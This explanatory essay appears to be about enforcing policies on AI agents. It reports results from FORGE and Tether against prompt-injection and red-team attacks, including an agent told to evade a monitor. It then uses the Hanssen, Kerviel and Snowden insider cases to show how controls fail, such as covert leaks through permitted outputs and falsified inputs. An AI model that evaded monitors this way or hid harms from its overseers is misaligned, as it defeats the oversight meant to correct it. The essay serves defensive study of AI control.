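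On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 14.1% to 0.9%. Without any attack, the agent completed 62.5% of its tasks, down from 83.7% without FORGE. A stricter policy, which forbade consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced successful attacks to 0.6% and completed tasks to 33.2%. Some of the remaining attacks counted as successes only because the agent attempted a call, even though FORGE blocked it. Excluding those, 0.2% of attacks succeeded under FORGE's own policy, all through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

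Enforcement interfered much less with the work of a system of agents that consult US drug labels, where the rule forbade nothing the task needed. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents accessed the labels 40 times without the required approval. With FORGE they never did, and they still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. When FORGE blocked a request, the agent asked for approval and tried again, which took slightly more time and money.

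*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tackles a harder case, agents that run commands on a computer. The text of a command may not reveal its effects, since a short script can read any file or contact any server. The engine therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back any network traffic. If these effects comply with the policy, Tether makes them real. Otherwise it discards them.

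Tether gives files labels such as "public" or "sensitive", and the labels travel with the data. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then reruns the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the report is now sensitive. It still blocks the second upload if the agent copies the inventory through temporary files first.

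Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove seven guarantees for their policy of 24 rules. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machines. Another is that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. The proofs hold for sequences of any length and for an adversary who knows the whole policy, as long as the adversary cannot alter or bypass the monitor.

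The proofs cover abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". The software that translates operating-system events into these actions has no such proof, so the researchers tested it with generated cases and an AI agent told to evade it. The agent initially succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether did not detect some ways of giving a file a second name. After the researchers fixed the gaps, the agent never succeeded.

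On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and interrupted 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Auto Mode, an AI monitor for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the attacks and flagged 9.7% of the harmless runs. Giving Auto Mode Tether's policy in writing lowered those rates to 89.2% and 3.5%. Auto Mode also missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects Tether could observe.

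The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could model every action. In the two benchmarks, 28% and 22% of runs required a judgment about content, such as whether an agent had inserted malicious code into a file it had permission to edit. No formal monitor can make such judgments. Other runs used databases or background processes, which Tether can currently block but not analyse. The researchers refined their policy on runs from the benchmarks, so the rate of false alarms could be higher elsewhere. False alarms also matter more when real attacks are rare.

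### Harm that the policy does not describe

These results all concern a written policy. Ray's theorem guarantees that a gate will enforce *P*, and Tether's proofs guarantee seven stated properties. Neither can show that the policy covers every harm that matters, and a subversive agent has reason to look for harms the policy leaves out.

About a quarter of the runs in Tether's benchmarks needed a judgment about content, but that share depends on the tasks and attacks their designers chose. An agent that chose its attacks with Tether in mind could use only attacks that need such a judgment.

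A denied capability stays denied whatever the agent intends. Soundness in Theorem 1 covers every possible sequence of proposals, including those that an agent adapts each time it is blocked. The transfer cap therefore holds however capable the agent is, and the operator knows the most that any recipient can receive in a day. No statistical test of a judge offers that assurance. An operator can also deny whole capabilities without foreseeing each misuse. If an agent has no way to reach the network, it cannot upload a file, however well it disguises the contents.

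This answer is right when the operator can describe the harm as an action, the agent can do its job without that action, and the checker covers every route to it. Many serious harms meet these conditions, including large payments and the deletion of production data. The answer is much weaker when an action can be useful or harmful depending on its content, as with the reply that the retailer's agent has to write however narrow its access is.

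*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to ensure that the program passes none of it to its owner. Even if the customer prevents all unauthorised access, the program can hide information in outputs it is allowed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, which the owner must see. Strict rules about the bill's format can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero, and ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 messages.

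Lampson wrote that total isolation would solve the problem but was impractical, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. Another solution was to let the customer decide what each output contains. The retailer could approximate this by making its agent choose from 16 standard replies, which would limit the wording of each reply to at most four bits of information, but this would suit only a retailer with little need for an agent that writes.

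Lampson also noted that such a program can fail its customer by doing its job badly, which leaves wrong results as evidence, or by leaking data, which generally leaves no sign.

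## Robert Hanssen at the FBI: espionage through authorised access

Robert Hanssen was an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which leads the hunt for spies in the United States. He spent most of his career working against Soviet intelligence, and for much of it he was also selling it the FBI's secrets. He began in November 1979, three years after he joined, and spied in three periods (1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001) until the FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he was due to retire. He betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the US, at least three of whom were later executed, and handed over about 6,000 pages of classified documents. In return he received about $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

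The main public accounts of the Hanssen case are *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) and *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). The first is by the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, known as the Webster Commission after its chairman, William Webster. The second is by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. Investigators for both interviewed Hanssen.

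### What Hanssen could open

Every FBI employee had a Top Secret clearance, so clearance alone kept no employee away from any particular file. The limit on access was "need to know", the principle that employees may see only the classified information their work requires. This is least privilege applied to people, but for most of Hanssen's career the FBI relied mostly on employees to restrain themselves. Soon after he moved to the New York office in the late 1970s, he spent hours in a room of closed files, reading about Soviet espionage cases that had nothing to do with his job. He identified some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources this way.

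From 1995, the FBI's Automated Case Support system (ACS) enforced part of the principle in software. ACS held the FBI's case files, and agents could restrict a case to the office where it began or to people with a role in it. Some types of case, including those about human sources, were restricted by default. If someone without access searched for certain restricted cases, ACS hid the case and sent its lead agent an alert called a "silent hit". ACS sent these alerts only when it denied access, so Hanssen triggered none by opening files he was entitled to see.

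The Webster Commission judged that these restrictions appeared to work when agents used them properly, although an intern testing ACS before its launch had opened several restricted files in one afternoon. But many agents didn't use them properly. One specialist estimated that half of the agents she supported had not known they could restrict a case. Once she told them, they asked her to restrict about half of their cases. Agents also filed the same document in both a restricted case file and an open administrative file.

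Hanssen used only his ordinary access rights on the FBI's Automated Case Support system (ACS). As a headquarters supervisor, he could open cases that were normally limited to a field office. When he couldn't open a document, he could often read an unrestricted description of it. The FBI later found that he had viewed or downloaded thousands of files, about 500 of which should have had tighter restrictions. If the FBI had enforced its own standards perfectly, it would have blocked only a minority of the files, though perhaps the most sensitive ones.

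Some of Hanssen's conduct broke written rules that no software enforced, and some broke no rule at all:

| Conduct | Did a technical control stand in the way? | Did it break a written rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files his job required | No | No |
| Searching ACS for cases unrelated to his job | Not if the case was unrestricted | Yes, need to know |
| Searching ACS for his own name and address | No | Yes, need to know |
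| Carrying classified documents out to photograph or sell | No | Yes |
| Breaking into colleagues' computers in 1992 | Yes, but he got past it | Yes |
| Installing a password-breaking program | No | Yes, the ban on unauthorised software |
| Giving secrets to Soviet and Russian intelligence | No, this happened outside the FBI | Yes, the espionage laws |

A need-to-know rule is hard to automate because it depends on why someone wants a file. Software can check whether an employee is on a list, but someone has to decide who belongs on it. FBI managers or security staff learned of Hanssen's computer break-in and his password program, which were his most obvious technical violations, but his far more numerous searches on ACS went unnoticed.

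### Searching for his own investigation

In 1995 the FBI sent Hanssen to the State Department as a liaison officer. The job took a few hours a day, nobody supervised him, and his office computer was connected to the FBI's Automated Case Support system (ACS). He used it to check whether the FBI was investigating him. He searched for several spellings of his name, his home address and the code names of espionage investigations. He also searched for his "dead drops", the hiding places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, and for records showing whether the FBI had assigned anyone to watch those places.

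In spring 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's search for a spy inside US intelligence. He was the spy, but the FBI suspected a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer. Investigators had meant to keep the case off ACS, but colleagues had uploaded many of the documents through error or poor training. Within a day Hanssen knew the suspect's name. He also learned from ACS that the FBI had removed surveillance devices from the suspect's home. He concluded that the case had closed and that the FBI might now look elsewhere, possibly at him.

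ACS logged these searches, but the FBI reviewed its logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing, and nobody had made one. According to the Inspector General, an audit would have identified Hanssen as someone worth investigating, and he would have struggled to explain why he kept searching for his own address and drop sites. The Inspector General made this judgment in hindsight, but a fixed rule could have flagged an employee who searched for his own address, even if nobody suspected him.

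Such a rule might soon have stopped catching Hanssen. He told the Webster Commission that if the FBI had been monitoring computer use, he "probably wouldn't have been making the kind of queries" he made. A convicted spy's account of what would have deterred him is weak evidence, but this one fits Hanssen's habit of checking for danger. Monitoring might still have helped by making it riskier for him to collect documents or follow the investigation.

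### Three missed signs

In 1987 Hanssen returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit at FBI headquarters, which handled some of the most sensitive information about Soviet intelligence. Soon afterwards, he disclosed secrets to a Soviet defector he was interviewing. His colleagues concluded they couldn't trust him with highly sensitive information and informally tried to limit what he saw. A supervisor also learned of the breach, but nobody recorded it or took formal action. The FBI had no standard process for investigating security violations, and Hanssen kept his official access.

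In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, who was also an FBI agent, reported suspicions about him to a supervisor in Chicago. Among other things, Wauck had heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He and the supervisor later gave very different accounts of their conversation, but the Inspector General believed that Wauck had said enough to justify a follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the concerns, partly because no policy required him to pass them on. The FBI also had no central office to collect such reports. A check of Hanssen's finances might have been productive, because he had deposited much of the Soviet money in a savings account under his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

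In 1992 Hanssen broke into the computers of colleagues and supervisors and read documents about Soviet counterintelligence. He then became nervous and reported the break-in, claiming he had wanted to expose a security flaw. His managers accepted this explanation. Five years later, Earl Pitts, a former FBI agent who had pleaded guilty to spying, told investigators he had heard that Hanssen had hacked into an FBI computer. The FBI didn't follow this up because it already knew about the incident.

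When FBI technicians found a password-breaking program on Hanssen's computer at the State Department, he said he had needed an administrator's password to install a colour printer. He faced no discipline, and his personnel and security files contained no record of the matter.

Each incident had a possible innocent explanation, and the lack of records made it hard to consider them together. Careless disclosures, unexplained cash and a computer break-in would together have been a much better reason to check Hanssen's bank account and computer logs than any one alone. Even a complete file would not have proved espionage. One FBI section confirmed 149 breaches of classified information security in about five years, and presumably very few involved spies.

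### The wrong suspect and the Russian source

In 1985 and 1986, the FBI and CIA lost nearly all their significant human sources working against the Soviet Union. The FBI set up a task force to find out how the Soviets had identified two of its best sources, KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. The task force couldn't establish who within the FBI had had access to the two cases, because document controls were poor and employees had ignored the need-to-know rule. These lapses had also made it easier for Hanssen to steal information. In September 1987, the task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

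In 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whose spying explained many of the losses. It then searched for another mole, reportedly even more damaging, and decided early on that this person also worked for the CIA. Investigators focused on one officer and found no conclusive evidence, but the officer's sometimes suspicious behaviour helped convince them they had the right person. They eventually sent the Justice Department a 70-page report asking whether it could prosecute, although several senior FBI managers had serious doubts.

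The officer was innocent, and the FBI later exonerated him. During the search, it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. After years of close investigation, the FBI had suspected the wrong man and missed Hanssen, who had left many more signs.

In late 2000, the FBI obtained material from a Russian source that identified Hanssen. The Inspector General's public summary describes this material only as "information", and the full report is classified to protect sensitive sources. The FBI offered Hanssen a senior job at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily. On 12 February 2001 it found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a drop site. Six days later, agents arrested him after he left a package at another site.

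Detection therefore took about 21 years. Even then, the authorities learned of the first period of espionage only when Hanssen began cooperating after his arrest. His exposure depended on someone giving the other side's evidence of his spying to the FBI, whose own access rules and internal monitoring had not exposed him. An AI agent pursuing its own aim might have no outside partner who could give it away.

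### Reforms and another unread log

In 2003 the Inspector General made 21 recommendations, including a permanent unit to look for spies within the FBI, a central collection of negative information about employees, and proper records of security violations. He also recommended annual financial disclosure and random polygraph tests. For computers, he recommended real-time alerts about unauthorised access to sensitive cases, checks for employees looking up investigations of themselves, and better enforcement of need-to-know rules.

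These measures can harm employees and obstruct legitimate work. After Ames's arrest, the CIA's stricter polygraph programme produced several hundred unresolved cases. Some employees had their promotions and assignments on hold for years. All but a few of the cases proved unrelated to espionage. In October 2001 the FBI removed many access restrictions on ACS because they had hindered its investigation of the September 11 attacks.

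*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), a follow-up by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found significant progress, including an automated financial disclosure programme that covered about 10,000 employees in 2006. But the central collection of negative information was still not fully working, and the FBI had only recently agreed to let the new unit work exclusively on finding internal spies. The FBI was also still using ACS, having abandoned a replacement in 2005, and had just one official instructor for it. Its new information security plan did not address employees walking out with paper documents, as Hanssen had done.

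The review also describes Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI intelligence analyst who passed classified information to current and former Philippine officials. He had already done so while working in the US Vice President's office, but his polygraph before joining the FBI detected no deception. In November 2004 a colleague noticed that he had searched ACS for "Philippines" and "corruption", although his group worked on terrorism. She reported it to the security officer, who noted that employees had become more cautious since the Hanssen case.

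The officer doubted that anyone would conduct improper searches on a screen facing the room. He walked through the office a couple of times to see if anything looked unusual, but never considered checking the ACS log. In March 2005 US immigration officials asked about Aragoncillo's involvement in the case of a former Philippine police official. The FBI did not audit his ACS use until that summer, and by then he had been misusing the system for about ten months. The audit found that he had regularly searched for his own name and had downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his work.

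This was much faster than the 21 years it took to catch Hanssen, and alert colleagues clearly helped. But the FBI had a log and a specific allegation, and nobody connected the two for months. An ACS audit in November 2004 would probably have revealed at least some of the improper searches.

### What a policy layer would have changed

A modern policy layer could have denied access to every case by default and opened only those an employee's work required. This would probably have kept Hanssen out of the roughly 500 files that lacked proper restrictions, and many others the FBI had left generally available. Labels that stay with a document when someone copies it, like those in the Tether system, would also have prevented FBI agents from exposing a restricted document by filing it again.

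The experience of the FBI's New York office suggests that narrower access would have reduced the damage. The office distrusted ACS and generally refused to upload certain types of national security information. According to the Webster Commission, Hanssen's use of ACS endangered only two human sources run from New York, both because other offices had uploaded information from New York's paper documents. The Washington office had uploaded more, and many of its sources were compromised. The offices may have differed in other ways, including how many sources they had, so the comparison can't establish that narrower access explains the difference.

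But a policy layer would still have had to let Hanssen do his job, which in the Soviet Analytical Unit involved access to the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources and operations. Much of what he sold after 1985 came from his first posting there. He named Motorin and Martynov to the KGB within two months of resuming his espionage, but Ames had already named both, so stopping Hanssen alone might not have saved them. The Webster Commission acknowledged that it is difficult to prevent theft by an employee who is entitled to read most of what he steals.

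Hanssen carried printed files out of the building, which an AI agent cannot do. But he could also have memorised secrets, which no document control would have prevented. An agent could similarly include what it has read in a report that its job requires it to send.

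## Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale: false records and alerts explained away

Unlike Hanssen, who mostly exploited what his employer let him read, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, exploited his ability to enter data. Between 2005 and January 2008 he made huge unauthorised bets on stock markets and hid them by entering invented trades in the bank's records. When the bank discovered the fraud, it had an open bet of €49 billion, more than its entire capital. The affair cost it €4.9 billion.

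The most detailed account is *Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's internal investigators, the General Inspection department. They traced the trades and emails closely, but could not question Kerviel's former manager, who had left the bank, or ask Kerviel's assistant about possible collusion while the criminal investigation was under way.

### A limit that invented trades could satisfy

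A trading position is a holding or contract that gains or loses value as a price moves. A long position, such as shares a trader has bought, gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. A hedge is a position that offsets another, so a loss on one comes with a gain on the other.

Much of Kerviel's job was hedging. He sold clients turbo warrants, which let them bet on a share or a market index, and hedged the risk this created for the bank. From July 2007 he also bought competitors' warrants when they looked mispriced and hedged them with futures, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset later at a price fixed now. Neither activity required a large bet on whether the market would rise or fall.

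Net exposure is what remains after subtracting opposite positions from each other. Gross, or nominal, exposure is the value of all positions added together. A well-hedged desk can have a large gross exposure and still lose little when the market moves, so the bank limited the net exposure of Kerviel's desk to €125 million at the end of each day.

Suppose a trader under this limit buys index futures worth €1,000 million and then records a sale of €950 million that never took place:

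| | What the trader did | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | €1,000 million | €1,000 million |
| Sold | Nothing | €950 million |
| Net exposure | €1,000 million | €50 million |
| Gross exposure | €1,000 million | €1,950 million |
| Result if the index falls 10% | Loss of €100 million | Loss of €5 million |

The software correctly calculates that €50 million is below the limit of €125 million and finds no breach, but the true exposure is eight times the limit. Kerviel's manager checked the desk's net position against the limit, and Société Générale's inspectors judged that he did this satisfactorily. He still missed the fraud because the net position already included the invented trades.

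A policy layer that enforced the same limit before every trade would have done no better, because Kerviel could have alternated false sales with real purchases, keeping each below €125 million, and every step would have complied with the limit.

A limit on gross exposure is much harder to evade. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the recorded trades, with purchases positive and sales negative, then net exposure is |Σ*x*ᵢ| and gross exposure is Σ|*x*ᵢ|. Inventing a trade can reduce net exposure but always increases gross exposure. To get around a gross limit, Kerviel would have had to hide his real trades, which the bank's broker also recorded.

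His desk had no gross limit. France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, criticised this in its July 2008 decision fining the bank €4 million (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). It accepted that net limits can be suitable for tracking market risk, but pointed out that they cannot reveal very large individual trades.

A gross limit would have had to be generous, since traders who profit from small price differences need to trade large amounts. But the desk's authorised trading in competitors' warrants required only about €916 million of futures in total in the second half of 2007, while Kerviel's hidden position passed €30 billion that July. A cap of several billion euros would have left ample room for his client business and still stopped bets of that size, though not the smaller ones he made in 2005 and 2006.

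### What the controls did not watch

An invented trade has no real counterparty, meaning nobody on the other side, so it falls apart as soon as someone asks that party to confirm it. Kerviel had spent more than two years as a trading assistant and knew when the bank sought confirmation. He used three kinds of trade that gave him time:

- **Trades with a distant start date.** By market convention, the parties confirm these only a few days before they take effect.
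- **Trades with ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank.** The bank did not seek confirmation of internal trades and compared the two sets of accounts only once a month.
- **Trades with a placeholder such as "pending" as the counterparty.** Staff used these legitimately when a client's details were not yet in the system.

Kerviel cancelled each invented trade before the check was due and replaced it with another. The inspectors counted 947 invented trades that hid his positions, but cautioned that the list might be incomplete and might include a few genuine booking errors.

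He also had to hide his profits and losses. In March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The two trades cancelled out as a position but created a false loss of €22.7 million, which concealed a real gain. The inspectors found 115 trades of this type and nine false adjustments to the value of his positions. The bank checked these adjustments only at the end of the month.

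According to the inspectors, the bank had no controls on:

- trades that someone had cancelled or modified
- trades with a deferred start date
- trades with placeholder counterparties
- positions with a high nominal value
- adjustments that someone made and reversed within a month

They thought checks on these would probably have exposed the fraud. Most of the checks would be easy to write as deterministic rules, such as an alert when a trader repeatedly cancels trades before confirmation.

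The bank's own auditors had recommended some of these rules in advance, namely stronger checks on confirmations, modifications and cancellations. The Commission bancaire found that the bank had been slow to act because it underestimated the risks of activities that seemed to involve little market risk.

The bank had also planned to stop traders from entering trades themselves, but the change was not due to reach Kerviel's desk until 2008. Until then he could create, modify and delete the records that the limit depended on. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof does not cover this weakness, because Kerviel controlled the input to the software that calculated his exposure and did not need to tamper with the software itself.

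A rule for an AI agent can fail in the same way. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, the gate blocked forbidden cancellations because it checked a booking record that the lying customer could not change. If the agent could edit the fields the gate checks, it could make a forbidden cancellation look permitted.

### At least 74 alerts

The controls flagged many of the invented trades. Press accounts often say that Kerviel set off 93 alerts. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* and Nick Sawyer's *Opening up*, both from the trade publication Risk.net, attribute this figure to the bank's interim report of February 2008. But the table in that report, which the bank published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), lists 75. The Los Angeles Times' *Bank ignored warning signs* also gave 75.

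The final report in May revised the list to 74 alerts, dating from June 2006 to January 2008. The inspectors linked 39 of them directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, but could not link the other ten.

The inspectors counted any email exchange in which control staff discussed an anomaly in Kerviel's trades, so not all 74 alerts were automatic alarms. One began when Kerviel himself asked why his brokerage fees were so high, and another finally exposed him. The list leaves out warnings from outside the bank.

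Some typical alerts show how staff closed them:

| What staff noticed | How they responded |
|---|---|
| Trades with no confirmed counterparty, several times in 2007 | Followed procedure without verifying what Kerviel told them |
| A trade missing from the broker's records, February 2007 | Accepted an email saying that the trade would be cancelled |
| Differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the earnings that the bank and ClickOptions recorded, June 2007 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty, and did not tell their superiors |
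| Repeated breaches of market risk limits | Blamed recurring problems with recording trades, notified Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figures returned to normal |

The Independent's *SocGen trader was questioned about deals before €50bn bet* quotes Jean-Pierre Mustier, then head of the investment bank, as saying that Kerviel usually responded to an alert by admitting a mistake. Kerviel then cancelled the trade and entered a similar one. This removed the discrepancy, as the control staff had wanted, and often closed the alert.

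PwC (2008), the accounting firm that reviewed the bank's controls, concluded that staff had confused resolving discrepancies with checking that the explanations for them were true. The inspectors found only three cases in which staff broke procedure on controls that could have revealed the fraud. In the other cases, the procedures generally required staff to obtain an explanation or correction, but not to verify it or to report large anomalies to a superior.

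Kerviel used seven forged emails when staff wanted evidence. Most appeared to come from outside banks and contained details of supposed trades. The inspectors later searched Société Générale's email archive and found that no such messages had arrived from the named senders. Staff could have discovered the forgeries earlier by contacting a sender.

Control staff could also receive an answer that looked independent but came from Kerviel. In July 2007 they asked his trading assistant about a discrepancy. The assistant belonged to a separate division and was supposed to provide a first check on the trader, but he asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged. The inspectors suspected collusion, but according to Société Générale's *Kerviel case* (2016), the courts held Kerviel solely criminally liable.

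Nobody had a complete picture of the alerts. Control teams specialised in different products, and Kerviel varied his methods so that he seldom dealt with the same people. The Commission bancaire noted that the bank had no way to identify when one trader had an unusually high number of anomalies. The teams were also overworked, and alerts about honest traders were common.

### The phone call that exposed the fraud

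By the end of 2007 Kerviel had closed his bets on market indexes and had a profit of about €1.5 billion. He hid it with eight invented trades, which he first recorded as agreements with ClickOptions. In early January he changed the counterparty to a small outside firm.

This was a mistake, because trades with an outside firm counted towards the risk that a counterparty might fail to pay, while trades within the bank's group did not. On 7 January the bank's risk system showed an enormous exposure to the firm. A member of the support staff asked Kerviel about it and later admitted that she had not understood his explanation. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, the warning disappeared the next day, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

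But the accounting department had received a copy of the data on 8 January, the day before Kerviel cancelled the trades. It used this copy to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks. On 15 January, the result was far too high, and the accountants traced it to the eight trades. Kerviel could no longer make the problem disappear by changing the records.

Over the next three days he gave several explanations that the accountants couldn't follow. After learning that the small firm was the source of the problem, he said the true counterparty was a large bank, a change that would have reduced the risk figure from about €3 billion to €390 million. On 18 January he supplied a forged email to support this claim.

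That evening a manager suggested phoning his own contact at the large bank. The call, on Saturday 19 January, showed that the trades were fictitious. By the next day Société Générale had found the €49 billion bet.

The phone call came about two and a half years after Kerviel's first invented trades. An automatic calculation had identified the anomaly, as others had before, but the call settled the matter because the answer came from someone Kerviel could not influence. The control staff had often asked good questions, but they failed because they accepted Kerviel's answers without checking them independently. An AI monitor that accepts an agent's stated reasons for an action makes the same mistake.

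Kerviel had no open bet on market indexes at the end of December. He built the €49 billion position, a bet that markets would rise, between 2 and 18 January. The bank sold it over three days in very unfavourable conditions and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his hidden €1.5 billion profit from 2007. A similar phone call on 8 January could have prevented much of the loss, because Kerviel was still building the position then.

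### The cash that invented trades could not produce

The bank's cash flows were the most promising source of an earlier warning. A bank that buys or sells futures must pay a deposit, and then pays or receives cash each day as prices move. Kerviel's real futures therefore required money, but the invented trades that supposedly offset them did not.

Société Générale's equity derivatives department had 1,365 employees. From April 2007, Kerviel's main trading operation accounted for an average of a quarter of the deposits the department paid to its broker in Frankfurt, and in early November the share reached 60%.

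The broker sent the bank a daily statement that listed deposits by account. But the team that received it was responsible only for covering the total, and the inspectors found that the team didn't know one of the accounts belonged exclusively to Kerviel's operation. A monthly breakdown of the costs went only to an executive five levels above him, not to his immediate managers, who might have recognised the problem.

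The inspectors were cautious about how easily cash could have revealed the fraud. The bank settled daily gains and losses on futures in one combined payment, and Kerviel's trades had no visible effect on the total until mid-January 2008. Other operations on the same trading floor had legitimate cash balances of more than €1 billion. To detect the fraud from cash, someone would have had to compare Kerviel's cash with what his job required.

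How managers responded to warnings also mattered. In July 2007 the department's treasurer told the head of Kerviel's trading group about two loans of €500 million each for Kerviel's operation. The head asked Kerviel whether he needed to renew them. Kerviel replied that a client had repaid a product and he no longer needed the money, and the head did not pursue the matter.

There were other warning signs. Kerviel's declared earnings rose sixfold in 2007 to €43 million. He attributed €25 million of this to trading in competitors' warrants, but the inspectors estimated that this trading had earned about €3 million. In November the futures exchange Eurex asked the bank about his strategy and mentioned a purchase of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance department passed on Kerviel's explanation without verifying it. Kerviel took only four days off in 2007, according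 to Sawyer. Banks require traders to take longer holidays partly so that someone else has to handle their positions.

### What his superiors knew

According to Société Générale's account, Kerviel told investigators that he hid his positions and that the bank did not know about them. He later argued that his superiors knew what he was doing and even encouraged it.

Some of the evidence supports a limited version of his claim. From November 2004, Kerviel and his manager at the time exchanged emails about bets outside his job that he opened and closed within a day, and the manager tolerated them. In 2005 the manager discovered an unauthorised position of about €10 million that Kerviel had held overnight, and gave him only an informal reprimand. In April and May 2007 more senior managers learned that Kerviel's explanations for accounting anomalies did not make sense, and did nothing.

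None of this shows that anyone knew about a position of €30 billion. The inspectors concluded that his superiors did not know, but the inspectors worked for the bank, so this conclusion deserves less weight than their admissions about its controls. The bank also argues that Kerviel would not have hidden his trades if his managers had approved of them. This argument is weaker than it seems, because he would have had to deceive the control staff either way, and most of the forged emails went to them.

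The French courts held Kerviel criminally responsible but also blamed the bank. In March 2014 France's highest court of appeal, the Court of Cassation, upheld his five-year sentence for breach of trust, forgery and fraudulent data entry. But it overturned an order that he repay the full €4.9 billion. Le Club des juristes (2016), a legal think tank, explains that the lower court had ignored the bank's own faults when it set the damages.

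In September 2016, the Versailles appeal court reduced the sum Kerviel had to pay the bank to €1 million. It found him "partially responsible" and said the loss could not have occurred without the bank's "woefully inadequate" checks (Business Recorder, *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank*, 2016). The judgment concerned negligence, which does not require anyone to have known about the fraud. Société Générale (2016) stressed in its response that Kerviel had acted without its knowledge.

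In June 2016, a Paris labour court ruled that Kerviel's dismissal was unlawful because the bank had known about his misconduct before January 2008, having already seen him exceed trading limits. The bank replied that those breaches were tiny compared with the positions he had hidden. The Paris appeal court later held that his misconduct was serious enough to justify dismissal. The Cour de cassation (2021) quotes the appeal court's finding that the bank's grave failings did not make his faults less serious.

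If Kerviel's superiors did not know, the bank's main failure was relying on him for both its data and its explanations. The remedy is to take the data from sources the trader can't edit and to check the trader's explanations with someone else. The bank has since begun to monitor nominal amounts, deleted trades and holidays, and created a department to oversee security across its trading operations.

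If his superiors did know, better data would have changed little as long as the alerts went to them. They had a reason to ignore the alerts, since Kerviel produced 59% of his desk's declared trading earnings in 2007. The bank would have needed to send the alerts to people who did not benefit from his profits and to enforce a gross limit that his managers could not raise.

The evidence best supports a position between the two, that managers tolerated small violations but did not know about the enormous ones. This tolerance made the fraud harder to detect, because another breach was no reason for alarm on a desk that regularly exceeded its limits. The Commission bancaire found that the limits had come to work more as warnings than as the binding restrictions the regulations required.

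## Edward Snowden at the NSA: an insider who administered the systems

Edward Snowden worked for contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. In 2012 and 2013 he copied many classified documents, and in June 2013 journalists began publishing stories based on them. People still disagree about whether the disclosures were justified, but that disagreement doesn't affect what the case shows about technical controls.

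For most of his time at the NSA, Snowden was a systems administrator, someone who keeps computers and networks running and therefore needs powers that ordinary users lack. His job included running some of the systems that enforced the NSA's rules. Hanssen, by contrast, read files that other people managed, and Kerviel fed false data to controls that other people ran.

### Established and disputed facts

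The main official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which still has many redactions. To avoid interfering with a possible prosecution, the committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. It relied on intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers.

Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received documents from Snowden, argued in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* that four of the six examples of Snowden's dishonesty in the review's public summary were false. For instance, the committee said that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma, but Gellman had seen a state record of one from 2004. Gellman has a stake in the story, and these disputes concern Snowden's biography more than his methods, but they are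 still a reason for caution where the review is the only source.

It is uncertain how many documents Snowden took. The review says that he removed more than 1.5 million, but the House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) calls this an estimate. Gellman quotes General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, as saying that the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". Snowden's lawyer called the figure "nonsensical" in The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden In New Report* (2016). By August 2016, the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 documents, less than 0.1% of the estimate. The NSA seems to have had a better record of what Snowden could reach than of what he took.

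The two sides also disagree about when his unauthorised mass downloads began. The review dates them from July 2012, but Snowden says he was downloading documents for HEARTBEAT, a programme his managers had authorised. In either case, an administrator in his position could have had a legitimate reason to copy files in bulk.

The best evidence that Snowden used colleagues' credentials concerns one colleague. *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a memo from the NSA to Congress, describes a civilian employee who admitted letting Snowden use his digital certificate, which gave access to classified information that the employee knew the NSA had denied to Snowden. According to the memo, the employee also typed his password at Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it without the employee's knowledge. A Reuters report claimed that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to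 25 co-workers to give him their logins and passwords. Snowden called the report wrong and denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues, according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014).

The memo is the NSA's own summary, and no court has tested its claims. But the employee's admission was against his own interest, so the claim that at least one credential was shared is much better supported than the figure of 20 to 25.

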